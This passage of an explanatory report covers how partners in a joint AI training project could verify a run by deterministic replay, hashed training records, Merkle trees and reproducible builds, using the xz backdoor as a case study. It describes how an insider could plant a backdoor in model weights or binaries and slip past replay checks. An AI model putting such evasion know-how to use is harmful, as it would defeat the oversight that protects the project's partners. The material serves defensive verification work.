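4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the cluster did. If $g_1$ is the total from the first machine, and so on, the sum is $((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4))+(g_5+g_6)$.
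5. It updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one.

The device adds each of the 48 gradients to a running total, so it never has to hold them all at once. It can save unfinished totals to disk.

At the speeds Gensyn measured, replaying the whole run this way would take one H100 about 2.4 years, with a typical step taking about 15 minutes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check some of the steps, so that together they cover the run. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor must first replay the steps after the earlier checkpoint, so it makes more sense to assign segments of 100 steps. There are about 810 segments, and each would take one H100 about a day. In a joint project, the partners could divide the segments among their own data centres.

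The hashes make each small check useful because they let an auditor find the exact step at which a replay diverges from the original. Gensyn hashed every GPU's data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. This took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time in a test on six machines. Gensyn ran the hashing on the machines' CPUs and expects to remove nearly all of the delay by moving the hashing to the GPUs.

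The reproducible arithmetic slowed training much more. Without the hashing, training took 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training in PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times as long on six. The ratio was lower on six machines mainly because the slow network between them delayed PyTorch more, so on a faster network the ratio might stay nearer to 6.8. With the hashing, training on six machines took about 6.7 times as long.

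RepOps was even slower with 16-bit numbers, taking 12.2 times as long as PyTorch on one machine, so Gensyn chose 8-bit whole numbers for OPEN-1B. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run with the same recipe, on a loss of about 2.6. Gensyn also used only a tenth as much data as the makers of OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

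OPEN-1B is strong evidence that a developer can finish a sizeable training run under these rules. There is less public evidence that outsiders can replay it on other hardware. Gensyn restarted the run several times and used the hashes to check the repeated steps, but those repeats were part of the original training run. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices.

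Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary", so a joint project would need the right to inspect its source code. A malicious operation inside the library would give the same result in the original run and in every replay, so comparing them would not reveal it. The partners could also write their own library that follows the same rules and use it to check RepOps independently.

### Sums that come out exact

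If a calculation never rounds, neither the order of addition nor the design of the chip can change the result. Rhyner and colleagues used this idea in CertiSum, a method for 4-bit training that they published in November 2026.

In the 4-bit format they use, every number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbouring numbers. All the products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of some small unit. The chips add these products in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, which can hold any whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. If the products add up to less than $2^{24}$ units when their minus signs are ignored, every partial sum fits in 24 digits, so the chip's answer is exact whatever order it adds them in.

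Take two short rows of numbers, measured in these units:

$$a = (3, -4, 12) \qquad\qquad b = (2, 6, 1)$$

The products are 6, −24 and 12, which add up to −6. Without the minus sign they add up to 42, so every partial sum lies between −42 and 42 and fits easily. Checking only that the final answer is small would not be enough. For example, the sum $16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$ should equal 1, but a chip with 24 binary digits loses the 1 in the first addition and gets 0.

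Adding up the products without their signs for every sum would take as much work as the matrix multiplication itself. CertiSum instead calculates three figures for each row, ignoring signs: the total of its numbers $L$, the largest number $M$ and the total of the squares $Q$. It can reuse these figures for every sum that involves the row. If $T$ is the total of the products without their signs, then

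$$T \le L_a M_b \qquad\qquad T \le L_b M_a \qquad\qquad T^2 \le Q_a Q_b$$

In the example, the three limits on $T$ are $19 \times 6 = 114$, $9 \times 12 = 108$ and $\sqrt{169 \times 41} \approx 83$. The smallest is far below $2^{24}$, so the chip's answer must be exact.

If a sum fails this test, CertiSum runs two tighter tests that require more computation. If those fail too, it recalculates the sum exactly, for example by splitting it into shorter sums or using whole numbers with many more digits. When several GPUs share a sum, the program combines their exact totals and rounds once at the end. The quick test rarely succeeds in attention and most weight-gradient calculations, so CertiSum goes straight to the exact method for them. These calculations make up 46 to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

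The certificate relies on the chip returning an exact answer whenever that answer fits in 24 digits. Some circuits do not, including the H100's 8-bit circuit, which keeps too few digits after the point. Partners would therefore have to test each type of chip before relying on the method. They would also need matching versions of all operations outside the matrix sums. Rhyner and colleagues used shared lookup tables for some of these operations and specified the rounding in others.

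With CertiSum, the 8-billion-parameter model had the same loss on the MI350X and the GB200 at all 200 steps, on both web text and code. The hashes of the final weights and optimizer states also matched. Both results held whether training used one GPU or four. On AMD chips, the training state also stayed identical when the parallel layout changed in ways that had made ordinary 4-bit training diverge.

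The comparison between makers covered only 819,200 tokens, with a single text of 4,096 tokens at each step. The four-GPU version did not split any sum between GPUs, and Rhyner and colleagues tested split sums only on AMD chips. The results show that the arithmetic can match across makers, but they don't yet show that it would match in a long run on a large, mixed set of machines.

CertiSum made each training step 11.8 to 60.5% slower on the larger inputs and 15.4 to 77.3% slower on the smaller ones, compared with similar 4-bit training without exact sums. The delay depends partly on the data. Switching from web text to computer code barely affected the speed of ordinary training but lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16 to 22%, mostly because the program spent longer testing sums and calculating them exactly. Rhyner and colleagues measured these times only on AMD chips.

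### Imitating the original chip

The partners can use these methods only if they choose them before the original run starts. If they trained with ordinary arithmetic, they could still try to make the second machine imitate the first one's rounding. Khattak and colleagues built software models of AMD's matrix circuits for this kind of work, adding to their earlier models of NVIDIA's. After several corrections, the models of AMD's MI300 matched the real chips on at least 10 million random inputs for each number format.

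The software model imitates only the matrix circuit, which performs just one part of a training run, and it is slow. A test of one million inputs took about 13 minutes with the software model and one or two minutes on the GPU. For now, such models seem better suited to settling a dispute over one operation than to replaying a segment. If two replays first differed at a particular matrix multiplication, the partners could use the model to calculate what an untampered chip should have produced.

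### How far the tests are from frontier scale

| Method | How the results come to match | Largest language-model test | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | The second party copies logged rounding decisions | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning only | Three types of NVIDIA GPU, with matching weights | 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the second party |
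| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Every chip follows the same rules | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | Trained on H100s; replay program also supports Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long as 16-bit PyTorch |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Sums are exact | 8 billion parameters, 819,200 tokens in the test across makers | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200, with matching training states | 11.8–60.5% over similar 4-bit training, on larger inputs |

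The slowdowns are not directly comparable because each team used a different baseline. Gensyn compared its system with 16-bit training. CertiSum was about as fast as 16-bit training, or slightly faster, on the larger inputs, because 4-bit arithmetic saves more time than the exact sums add. Exact sums therefore look more promising for a large project, although Gensyn has tested its method on a far longer run.

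OPEN-1B has about a thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek's larger V4 model and used about one-eightieth as much data. CertiSum's test across chip makers used a model with one two-hundredth as many parameters as V4 and about one forty-millionth as much data. None of the three teams tested a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's, which would need matching rules for choosing the experts and for moving data between them.

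Communication could also become a bigger problem on large clusters. Gensyn's fixed-order method for combining gradients took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's NCCL on two machines, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six. Part of the last increase came from the fact that six machines can't be repeatedly paired off evenly, but a frontier run may use thousands of GPUs.

A project of that size would be safer relying on a second data centre that has the same type of chip and is controlled by a partner other than the original operator. This would expose tampering that affected only the first data centre, but not a flaw or backdoor in the chip design. To guard against that too, the partners could train with exact sums from the start and replay a few segments on another maker's chips. Short replays are closest to what Rhyner and colleagues have tested, though the model would be about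 200 times larger.

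## What must the record of a run contain before someone else can replay it?

A partner with its own data centre can replay a segment only if it has the training record, which is everything the operator saved so that someone else could repeat the run. Developers already save much of this because they have to restart runs after hardware faults. But a team restarting its own run still has the original machines, their software and colleagues who remember last week's changes, and it usually needs only a good model at the end. The partner has only the record and must get the same numbers as the original run.

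### The state at each checkpoint

If the weights at the start of a segment are missing, the second party has to begin its replay at an earlier checkpoint or at the start of the run. Many developers keep a 16-bit copy of every weight for most of the arithmetic and a 32-bit copy for the optimizer to adjust. The record needs the 32-bit copy, because its extra digits can't be recovered from the 16-bit copy. It can omit the 16-bit copy, which the second party can produce by rounding.

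Losing the optimizer state makes the replay diverge at its first step. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($v$). Leaving out a tiny constant, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a weight's recent gradients have mostly cancelled out, so that $m$ is 0.001 while $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.01. Adam then moves the weight by a tenth of the learning rate. If Adam starts again with empty averages, it has only one gradient to go on, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ come out the same size, and the weight moves by the full learning rate. That is ten times as far, and possibly in the wrong direction.

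The record must contain each random number generator's seed and its position at the step where the replay starts. With the seed alone, a replay from step 70,000 would draw the numbers that the original run used at step 1. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the numbers a run actually draws separately from the seed among the things that determine a trained model, because those numbers can also depend on how the software schedules work across machines.

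Some runs have further state that is easy to leave out of the record. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B, it stored the weights in a 16-bit format in which very small gradients can turn into zero. To prevent this, the program multiplied the loss by a large factor and adjusted that factor during training, as Zhang, Roller and colleagues explain in *OPT* (2022). Programs of this kind normally skip an update when the factor makes a gradient too large to store, so a replay with the wrong factor could skip different updates.

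### The exact data and its order

A list of sources does not determine what a model trained on. The Marin project, run by the non-profit Open Athena, develops large language models in public. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) reports that the team began its latest large run with 152 open data sets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens as duplicates and another 13.66 billion in documents that shared 13-word sequences with the tests it planned to use. It then sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran about 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample from each group.

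Marin has published the list of sources and the processing code, so a second party could try to repeat the data preparation. It would need the same version of each data set and the same result from every filter. One missing document could spoil the replay. If a program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of 4,096 tokens, leaving out a 500-token document shifts the start of every later piece by 500 tokens.

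It is safer to save the data after filtering and after the tokenizer has cut the text into tokens and turned them into numbers. Argonne National Laboratory's course slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), advise developers to choose the tokenizer before they start, because changing it makes all the prepared files useless. They also recommend deciding in advance how to pack documents together, since the packing affects the loss. Saving the final files also guards against tampering by an insider, because if the partners hash only the raw sources, an engineer can add documents unnoticed between filtering and training.

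The files still have to reach the model in the right order. With the software Argonne describes, the same seed, files and mixing proportions give each chip the same batches in every run. The record must also show how far through that sequence the run was at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a replay from a checkpoint would train on the wrong documents even with the complete data set.

### Settings, software and layout

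Many of the settings, or hyperparameters, change during the run. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists three update rules for different parts of that 535-billion-parameter model, and a learning rate designed to rise for the first 1% of training and then fall in a straight line to 5% of its peak. Halfway through such a schedule, the learning rate is about 53% of its peak. Someone who had the right peak and shape but thought the run was 10% longer would use about 57% at that step. The record should therefore give the actual value of each changing setting at every step, as well as the formula.

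The record must preserve the exact version of the code, including its bugs, because a replay with corrected code may not reproduce the original run. Before launching its main run, the Marin team found that the size of the weights in the model's last layer occasionally collapsed, about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. A calculation that the software had split across chips was giving wrong results, so the team rewrote it. If the fault had survived into the main run, a second party using the corrected code could not have reproduced the affected steps. The record also has to identify the exact programs that the compiler produced and the kernels that the software chose. Checking that the recorded code is what ran is a separate problem.

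The parallel layout can change which calculations are done, as well as the order of addition. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts, and each token (a piece of text) has to be sent to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Marin's software at first gave each destination a fixed amount of room and dropped whatever did not fit. According to *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026), it dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. A different layout could drop different assignments, so the replay would leave out parts of the calculation that the original included. This difference is much larger than rounding, and a method that computes exact sums, such as CertiSum, would not remove it.

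### Restarts, rollbacks and changes by hand

The record must include every change made to the run after it started, as well as the original settings file. Engineers changed the OPT-175B run many times. It used 992 GPUs for about two months, and hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss shot up, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also cut the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, reset the factor that multiplied the loss, and moved to a newer version of the training library Megatron mid-run. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they changed back.

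Rollbacks complicate a replay because the same step can happen twice. Suppose a run reaches step 12,000, goes wrong, and restarts from step 11,000 with a lower learning rate. The run now has two versions of step 11,500, and only the second led to the finished model. The record must show which branch the team kept and whether the second attempt used the same batches or moved on to new ones. The abandoned branch is worth saving too, since an insider could use rollbacks to try several versions of a segment and pick the one that suited them.

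Meta released the engineers' full logbook for OPT-175B, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The logbook is 114 pages long and covers a run that lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. Notes like these are useful because they give the engineers' reasons, but a replay program needs the exact step and exact new value of each change, in a form it can read.

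Later open runs had many changes too. The Marin team did not know the best recipe when it started training its first model, which had 8 billion parameters, so it planned to adapt along the way. While training its next model, which had 32 billion, the team moved the run to different hardware, switched the model's architecture and rebuilt the optimizer state (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025).

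Missing even a small change in that run would have made a replay fail. Marin's retrospective explains that the team used batches of 7,680 pieces of text instead of 8,192 from step 18,500 to step 21,010, because it temporarily had three groups of chips and 8,192 is not divisible by three. A replay that kept the old size would have been about 1.3 million pieces of text ahead of the original by step 21,010.

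To control sudden jumps in the loss, the team had the training program automatically skip updates when the loss or gradient was unusually large, according to Marin's log of the run. Whether a value counts as unusual depends on recent values, so a checkpoint has to include those too. If a gradient is close to the limit, a rounding difference could make the original run skip an update that the replay applies. A list of skipped steps would let the second party spot this immediately.

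Marin's 535-billion-parameter run went much more smoothly. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, calls it almost boring and reports that the system recovered from hardware failures by itself. But the team still changed the run several times. Open Athena had promised at the launch, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), to make further improvements while the model trained. Dial's chart of the loss marks five changes: a new method for moving data between experts, two changes to the data mix, and two increases in the length of text that the model processes at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. The number of tokens per step stayed at 46.1 million, so the number of pieces of text in each batch fell from about 11,300 to 2,800 and then 700.

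The Marin team made these changes to improve a healthy run, while many of Meta's were attempts to rescue a failing one. Better engineering may therefore reduce emergencies but still leave partners unable to fully describe a run on the first day. They would need to record and approve changes as they happened.

### Protecting the record with a Merkle tree

A record is only useful against an insider if nobody can rewrite it later. The operator could publish a hash of every file, but a long run might produce millions of them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines any number of hashes into one. With four files, it works like this:

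1. The operator hashes the checkpoint to get $h_1$, the data to get $h_2$, the code and settings to get $h_3$, and the log of restarts and changes to get $h_4$. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. It writes $h_1$ and $h_2$ one after the other and hashes the result to get $h_{12}$. It does the same with $h_3$ and $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$.
3. It joins $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ and hashes them to get a single hash, the root.

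$$\text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}) \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2) \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4)$$

The operator gives the partners only the root, which is 32 bytes. If a partner later wants to check the code and settings, the operator hands over that file, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The partner hashes the file, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks that the final hash matches the root. It does not need the other three files. If anyone has altered one character of the code, $h_3$ will be different, and so will $h_{34}$ and the root. In a tree with a million files, the partner needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, to check any one of them.

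An outsider could work out the contents of a short file, such as one containing only a learning rate, by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Most of the record does not exist when training starts, so one root at the beginning is not enough. At each checkpoint, the operator can build a new tree from everything it has saved since the previous checkpoint and include the previous root as one of the leaves. Each new root commits the operator to the whole history up to that point. The partners should keep their own dated copies of the roots so the operator cannot replace the entire series.

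The partners should choose which segments to replay only after they receive the root that covers them. If the three-state project announced in advance that it would replay segments 10, 200 and 700, the engineer could tamper with any of the others. Choosing at random afterwards keeps the engineer from knowing which segments will be checked. The operator must also produce the files promptly. A root does not show that anyone kept the files behind it, so the partners would have to treat a lost checkpoint as a failed check or, better, hold copies themselves.

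This arrangement stops an insider from altering the record to hide tampering. If an engineer edits the weights by hand at step 200,000 and later learns that the partners will replay that segment, the engineer can no longer replace the checkpoints on either side with a consistent pair, or change the list of batches to explain the difference. In Shavit's scheme, the developer similarly hands over a hashed version of its transcript.

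A hash can reveal later changes to a record, but not whether the record was true to begin with. If the engineer records clean code while the machines run an altered version, the hash looks normal, and only a replay can show that the record is false.

Changes made by hand are harder to judge, because an engineer can record a change accurately but give a false reason for it. For example, an engineer who wanted the model to miss 400 batches might record that the team skipped them because the loss jumped, when it had not. A replay that follows the log skips the same batches and matches the original run. If training is deterministic, however, the second party can test the stated reason by going back to the last checkpoint before the skip and training on the 400 batches. If the loss does not jump, somebody has to explain the entry.

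### Storage and the spacing of checkpoints

Checkpoints take up most of the space in the record. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter for a typical model trained with Adam: two for the 16-bit weight, two for the gradient, four for the 32-bit weight and eight for the two running averages. A checkpoint can leave out the gradient because the next step calculates a new one, so it needs only 14 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore about 14 terabytes, and a thousand of them take up about 14 petabytes.

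The training data is small compared with the saved checkpoints. At four bytes per token, the 18 trillion tokens that Marin used would fill 72 terabytes, about as much as five of these checkpoints. A project that has room to store its checkpoints has little reason to save only a recipe for its data rather than the data itself.

Keeping fewer checkpoints saves space but makes each replay longer. If a run lasts $D$ days and the operator keeps $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints of a model with $P$ parameters, then

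$$\text{storage} = 14\,P\,n \text{ bytes} \qquad\qquad \text{length of a segment} = \frac{D}{n} \text{ days}$$

Halving the storage doubles the segment. For a trillion-parameter model and a 100-day run, the choices look like this, assuming that the second party's chips are as fast as the originals and that smaller clusters lose no efficiency:

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Time to replay one segment, same number of chips | Time with a tenth as many chips |
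|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 1 day | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |

The middle row seems a reasonable choice for a partner with a much smaller data centre. The operator would need a connection that carries about 13 gigabits per second throughout the run to send that partner each checkpoint before the next one is ready.

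These figures depend on the optimizer. Marin trained most of its 535-billion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, an optimizer that normally keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two. A checkpoint would then need about 10 bytes per parameter, or 5.4 terabytes, compared with 7.5 terabytes for Adam. The run took roughly 390,000 steps, so a thousand checkpoints would be about 390 steps apart.

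If replays match bit for bit, the operator can also hash a thousand checkpoints but keep only every tenth one. To check segment 57, a second party starts from the last checkpoint saved before it, recreates the missing ones and compares each with its hash. This cuts storage to 1.4 petabytes but adds four or five segments to the average replay. The operator can space hashes even more closely, as in OPEN-1B.

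The partners could instead choose segments every week or two and delete the other checkpoints once the replays have matched. At ten checkpoints a day, two weeks of checkpoints would take up about 2 petabytes. However, a backdoor might be discovered months later, when the partners could no longer replay the segments they had not checked. Keeping a sparse set of checkpoints permanently would make that possible, although the replays would be long.

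### What developers disclose today

Fully open projects publish most of what a replay needs. Marin provides weights, checkpoints, the data recipe and the code for preparing data and training, and anyone could follow the 535-billion-parameter run on a live dashboard. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, say the project also shares experiments, hyperparameters and training logs, and they call the result fully reproducible. Olmo 3 32B, another open model, also has public weights, code and data recipes, according to the Google Open Source Blog.

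In model training, "reproducible" usually means something looser than a replay requires. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters, is public on GitHub and Discord. GitHub keeps a dated history of every file, but Discord is a chat service, so a second party would have to turn conversations into an exact list of steps and values. That may be good enough for researchers who want to build a similar model, but partners who want to match every bit would need one complete record, with hashes.

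Formal standards of openness also don't guarantee that someone else can replay a run exactly. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework goes further, and its highest level calls for raw data sets, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that even if a developer released all 17 of the framework's components, someone who rebuilt the model might still get different weights. Among the open models, OPEN-1B comes closest to what a replay needs, because its makers designed the run for outsiders to check.

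Leading commercial developers publish far less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form for the European Union, gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. It names one public data set, Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and describes the rest by type, such as source code and scientific material. OpenAI also used text generated by its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and by specialised models it does not name. Nobody could recreate that text exactly without those models and the settings used with them, so a replay would need the saved text.

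The EU form is meant to give the public a general picture of the training data, including how the company treats websites that object to the use of their data. It does not cover the order of the data, the training code, the hyperparameters or the checkpoints. OpenAI presumably keeps records of much of this internally, and members of a joint project could share such records with one another without publishing them. A developer could also publish a Merkle root without revealing any secrets. The GPT-6 Astra summary contains no hashes, so if OpenAI later showed an inspector its training data, the inspector could not use the summary to confirm that these were the files the company had used.

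## How can partners know that the recorded code is the code that ran?

The training record contains human-readable source code. A compiler must turn this code into a file of machine instructions, called a binary, before chips can run it. If the engineer in the three-state project alters only the binary, the partners will read and hash clean source code while the chips run the altered binary.

Attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software during the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) mentions this attack and warns that Python, the language of most training code, has the same weakness. Even a package written entirely in Python passes through a build tool, which could add code.

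### Compiling the same source twice

The usual defence is a reproducible build. According to the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* page, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. The build environment includes the versions of other software it uses, and settings such as the computer's language. Each of the three states could compile the training code on its own machines and compare hashes. If the engineer had altered the operator's binary, its hash would differ from the other two.

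Ordinary software often fails this test for innocent reasons:

| What differs | How it gets into the binary | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build tool writes in the current date and time | Every builder sets the same date, such as that of the last change to the source |
| File paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in, which may include a user's name | Everyone uses the same folder, or the compiler removes the path |
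| Ordering | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the build tool follows that order | The build tool sorts the files by name first |
| Unpinned dependencies | The build downloads whichever version of a library is newest that day | The project lists the exact version and hash of every input |

Most packages in the Linux distribution Debian can now be rebuilt to match the files users download. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a long-standing Debian contributor, gives figures from a service that rebuilds the packages and compares the results with those files. For each package, Debian saves a list of the software on the machine that built it, and the service installs the same versions before compiling. In May 2026 the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC and server processors in Debian's next release, and 98.3% of those that run on any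 processor. For the current release, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%.

Another set of tests varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences. Reproducible Builds reports that 36,485 packages (95.4%) came out identical in these tests and 1,256 (3.3%) did not. Most of the rest failed to compile.

Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian's software had started blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Levsen notes that the team can still grant exceptions. A few percent of packages are still not reproducible, and an attacker could choose to hide in one of them. But a training project needs only a small part of Debian. On a system that Levsen used as an example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible, and partners could repair or remove that many.

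The comparison also depends on who compiles the code. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, describes several third parties agreeing on the correct result and treating any deviation as suspect. In a project with three states, a majority vote would let two overrule the third, so all three hashes should have to match. If all three states used the same compromised compiler, they would still get the same bad binary.

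### What the xz backdoor got past

Reproducible builds start from source code, so an attacker can also try to change which source the builders use. This happened in 2024 to xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful code since 2021 and had become one of the project's maintainers. The attack had three steps:

1. Jia Tan added two files to the public repository, where the project keeps its source code. They looked like test data for the compression program but contained a hidden script and a compiled backdoor.
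2. Jia Tan made the release package by hand and uploaded it. It included an altered build script that was not in the repository.
3. When Debian or a similar distribution compiled the package, the altered script decoded one test file, used the result to extract the backdoor from the other, and added it to xz's library.

On some systems, the program that handles remote logins (ssh) loads the xz library. The attacker, who held a secret key, could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to xz. He published the discovery in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) before most distributions had adopted the affected versions.

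An ordinary reproducible build would have missed the attack, because everyone who compiled the release package under the same conditions would have got the same backdoored library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and recommends building from the repository instead. The researchers examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository, and for nine the researchers could not tell exactly where the code had come from.

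Checking the release package against the repository raises too many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts to their packages. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests compiling both versions and comparing the results, because harmless additions should not change the compiled library.

Malka tried this on the backdoored release, using a distribution called NixOS, and the two libraries matched. They matched because the malicious script acted only in Debian or RPM package builds (RPM is the format that Fedora uses). When Malka set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build, the libraries differed. The one from the release package was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained extra functions. The check can therefore work, but only under the conditions the attacker targeted.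 Partners in a joint project would have to compile the training code with the operator's exact settings, because a build with different settings might not activate the malicious code.

Other tools look for the attack itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, which limits the files that each stage of a build may read. When its creators barred the compile stage from reading xz's test files, Foreman flagged only the two that contained the backdoor. They already knew how the attack had worked when they wrote this rule, but it makes sense for almost any project because compiling a program rarely requires its test data.

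*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that detects backdoors by testing how software behaves. Lily runs a new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if an input makes the program use an unusual combination of operating system services and the previous version did not do the same on that input. Lily caught 90% of backdoors in individual code changes, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes, and 83% of backdoors in full releases, with false alarms on 4.3% of safe releases. It is poorly suited to the case of the engineer in the three-state project, because code that quietly alters a gradient only does arithmetic and need not use any operating system services.

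Every check that compares the repository with the release would have missed the altered build script if Jia Tan had put it in the repository too. Jia Tan had permission to do so but would have risked another developer reading the script.

### From a Linux package to a training run

A training job uses far more software than its own code. Each machine usually starts from a container image, which bundles most of the operating system, libraries and programs the job needs. The partners can rebuild some of this software from source, but for other parts they can only check that they all have the same file.

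| Part of the training software | What a partner can do |
|---|---|
| The project's own code | Compile it and compare hashes |
| Container image | Rebuild it from reproducible packages, with fixed dates and file order |
| Python packages | Rebuild those with a known source and known build tools, and hash the rest |
| Kernels compiled during the run | Save their source and binaries, recompile them and compare |
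| Results of automatic tuning | Save the choices, hash them and reuse them |
| Closed libraries and drivers from the chip maker | Hash them and compare them with copies obtained separately |
| Firmware and microcode inside the chips | Hash the files that the maker supplies, and ask the hardware which version it is running |

Levsen reports that reproducible container images of Debian already exist. Python is further behind. Cannon explains that its standard packages do not record where their source code came from, and most do not list the tools that built them. Only one of the two main package formats has room for such a list. A joint project could avoid the problem by collecting the source code of every Python package it uses and building the packages itself.

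Hashing the container image would not cover every kernel, because many are created after the job starts. The training software generates code for a particular operation and chip, compiles it during the run and stores the binary for reuse. The operator would have to save each of these binaries with its source code, so that a second party could compile the code and compare the files. On NVIDIA chips, the last stage of compiling uses a closed-source program, so a match shows that both sides used the same program but not that the program is free of tampering.

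Compiling cannot recreate the results of automatic tuning, because the fastest kernel depends on conditions at the time. The project can tune once before the run, commit to the list of fastest kernels and then switch tuning off. An insider could still influence the timing to favour a particular kernel, but only one that the partners had already checked.

Hatta counts NVIDIA's CUDA software, its cuDNN library and the GPU's microcode among the inputs that determine a model's weights. Partners without the source code cannot rebuild these, but they can each get a copy directly from NVIDIA and compare hashes. This would reveal whether an engineer had altered the operator's copy, but it would not reveal a backdoor that NVIDIA had shipped to everyone. A partner could also test NVIDIA's matrix library by replaying a segment with the matching kernels that Yang and colleagues wrote. If the weights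 still matched, the closed library must have given the expected results in that segment.

Artificial intelligence may also help partners check compiled files. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 flagged the backdoored xz library as malicious after comparing summaries of how it differed from an older version. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries. This is only one case, and the backdoor was already famous, so GPT-5 may have recognised it. Partners could still use the method to decide which changes in a new driver or library to examine more closely.

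Hash checks also rely on the software that performs them. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, describes a flaw in APT, the program that installs Debian packages. The flaw let an attacker on the network replace a package after APT had verified it. A week later, Nesbitt reported that Podman, a program for running containers, had fixed a flaw that let malicious images bypass its hash and signature checks. The partners should therefore check the installed files again with a separate program.

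Even if every binary is correct, the operator's machines might have loaded different ones. The training software can log the hash of each file as it loads, but an insider who controls the machine may be able to falsify the log. Attested hardware, which signs a statement of what it has loaded, would make falsification harder.

Partners can also check by replaying a segment of the run, provided that the second party compiles the recorded source itself. If the resulting weights match the originals bit for bit, the code that ran had the same effect on the weights in that segment as the recorded code. But a replay would not reveal code that did not change the weights, such as a program that copied them to an outsider.

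Reproducible builds remain useful because they make a mismatch easier to explain. Unless the second party can first recreate the operator's binary exactly, it cannot tell whether a replay failed because of tampering or a different compiler. Comparing binaries also takes far less compute than training, so the partners can catch some tampering before the run starts.

### Signed records of who built what

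Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. It might identify the build server, the source version and instructions the server used, and the hash of the binary it produced. The server signs the record with a secret key so that others can detect changes to it.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards for these records. At build level 1, the developer only has to provide a record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so that a malicious script cannot forge a record. Cannon expects that recording the missing information about Python packages will satisfy level 1.

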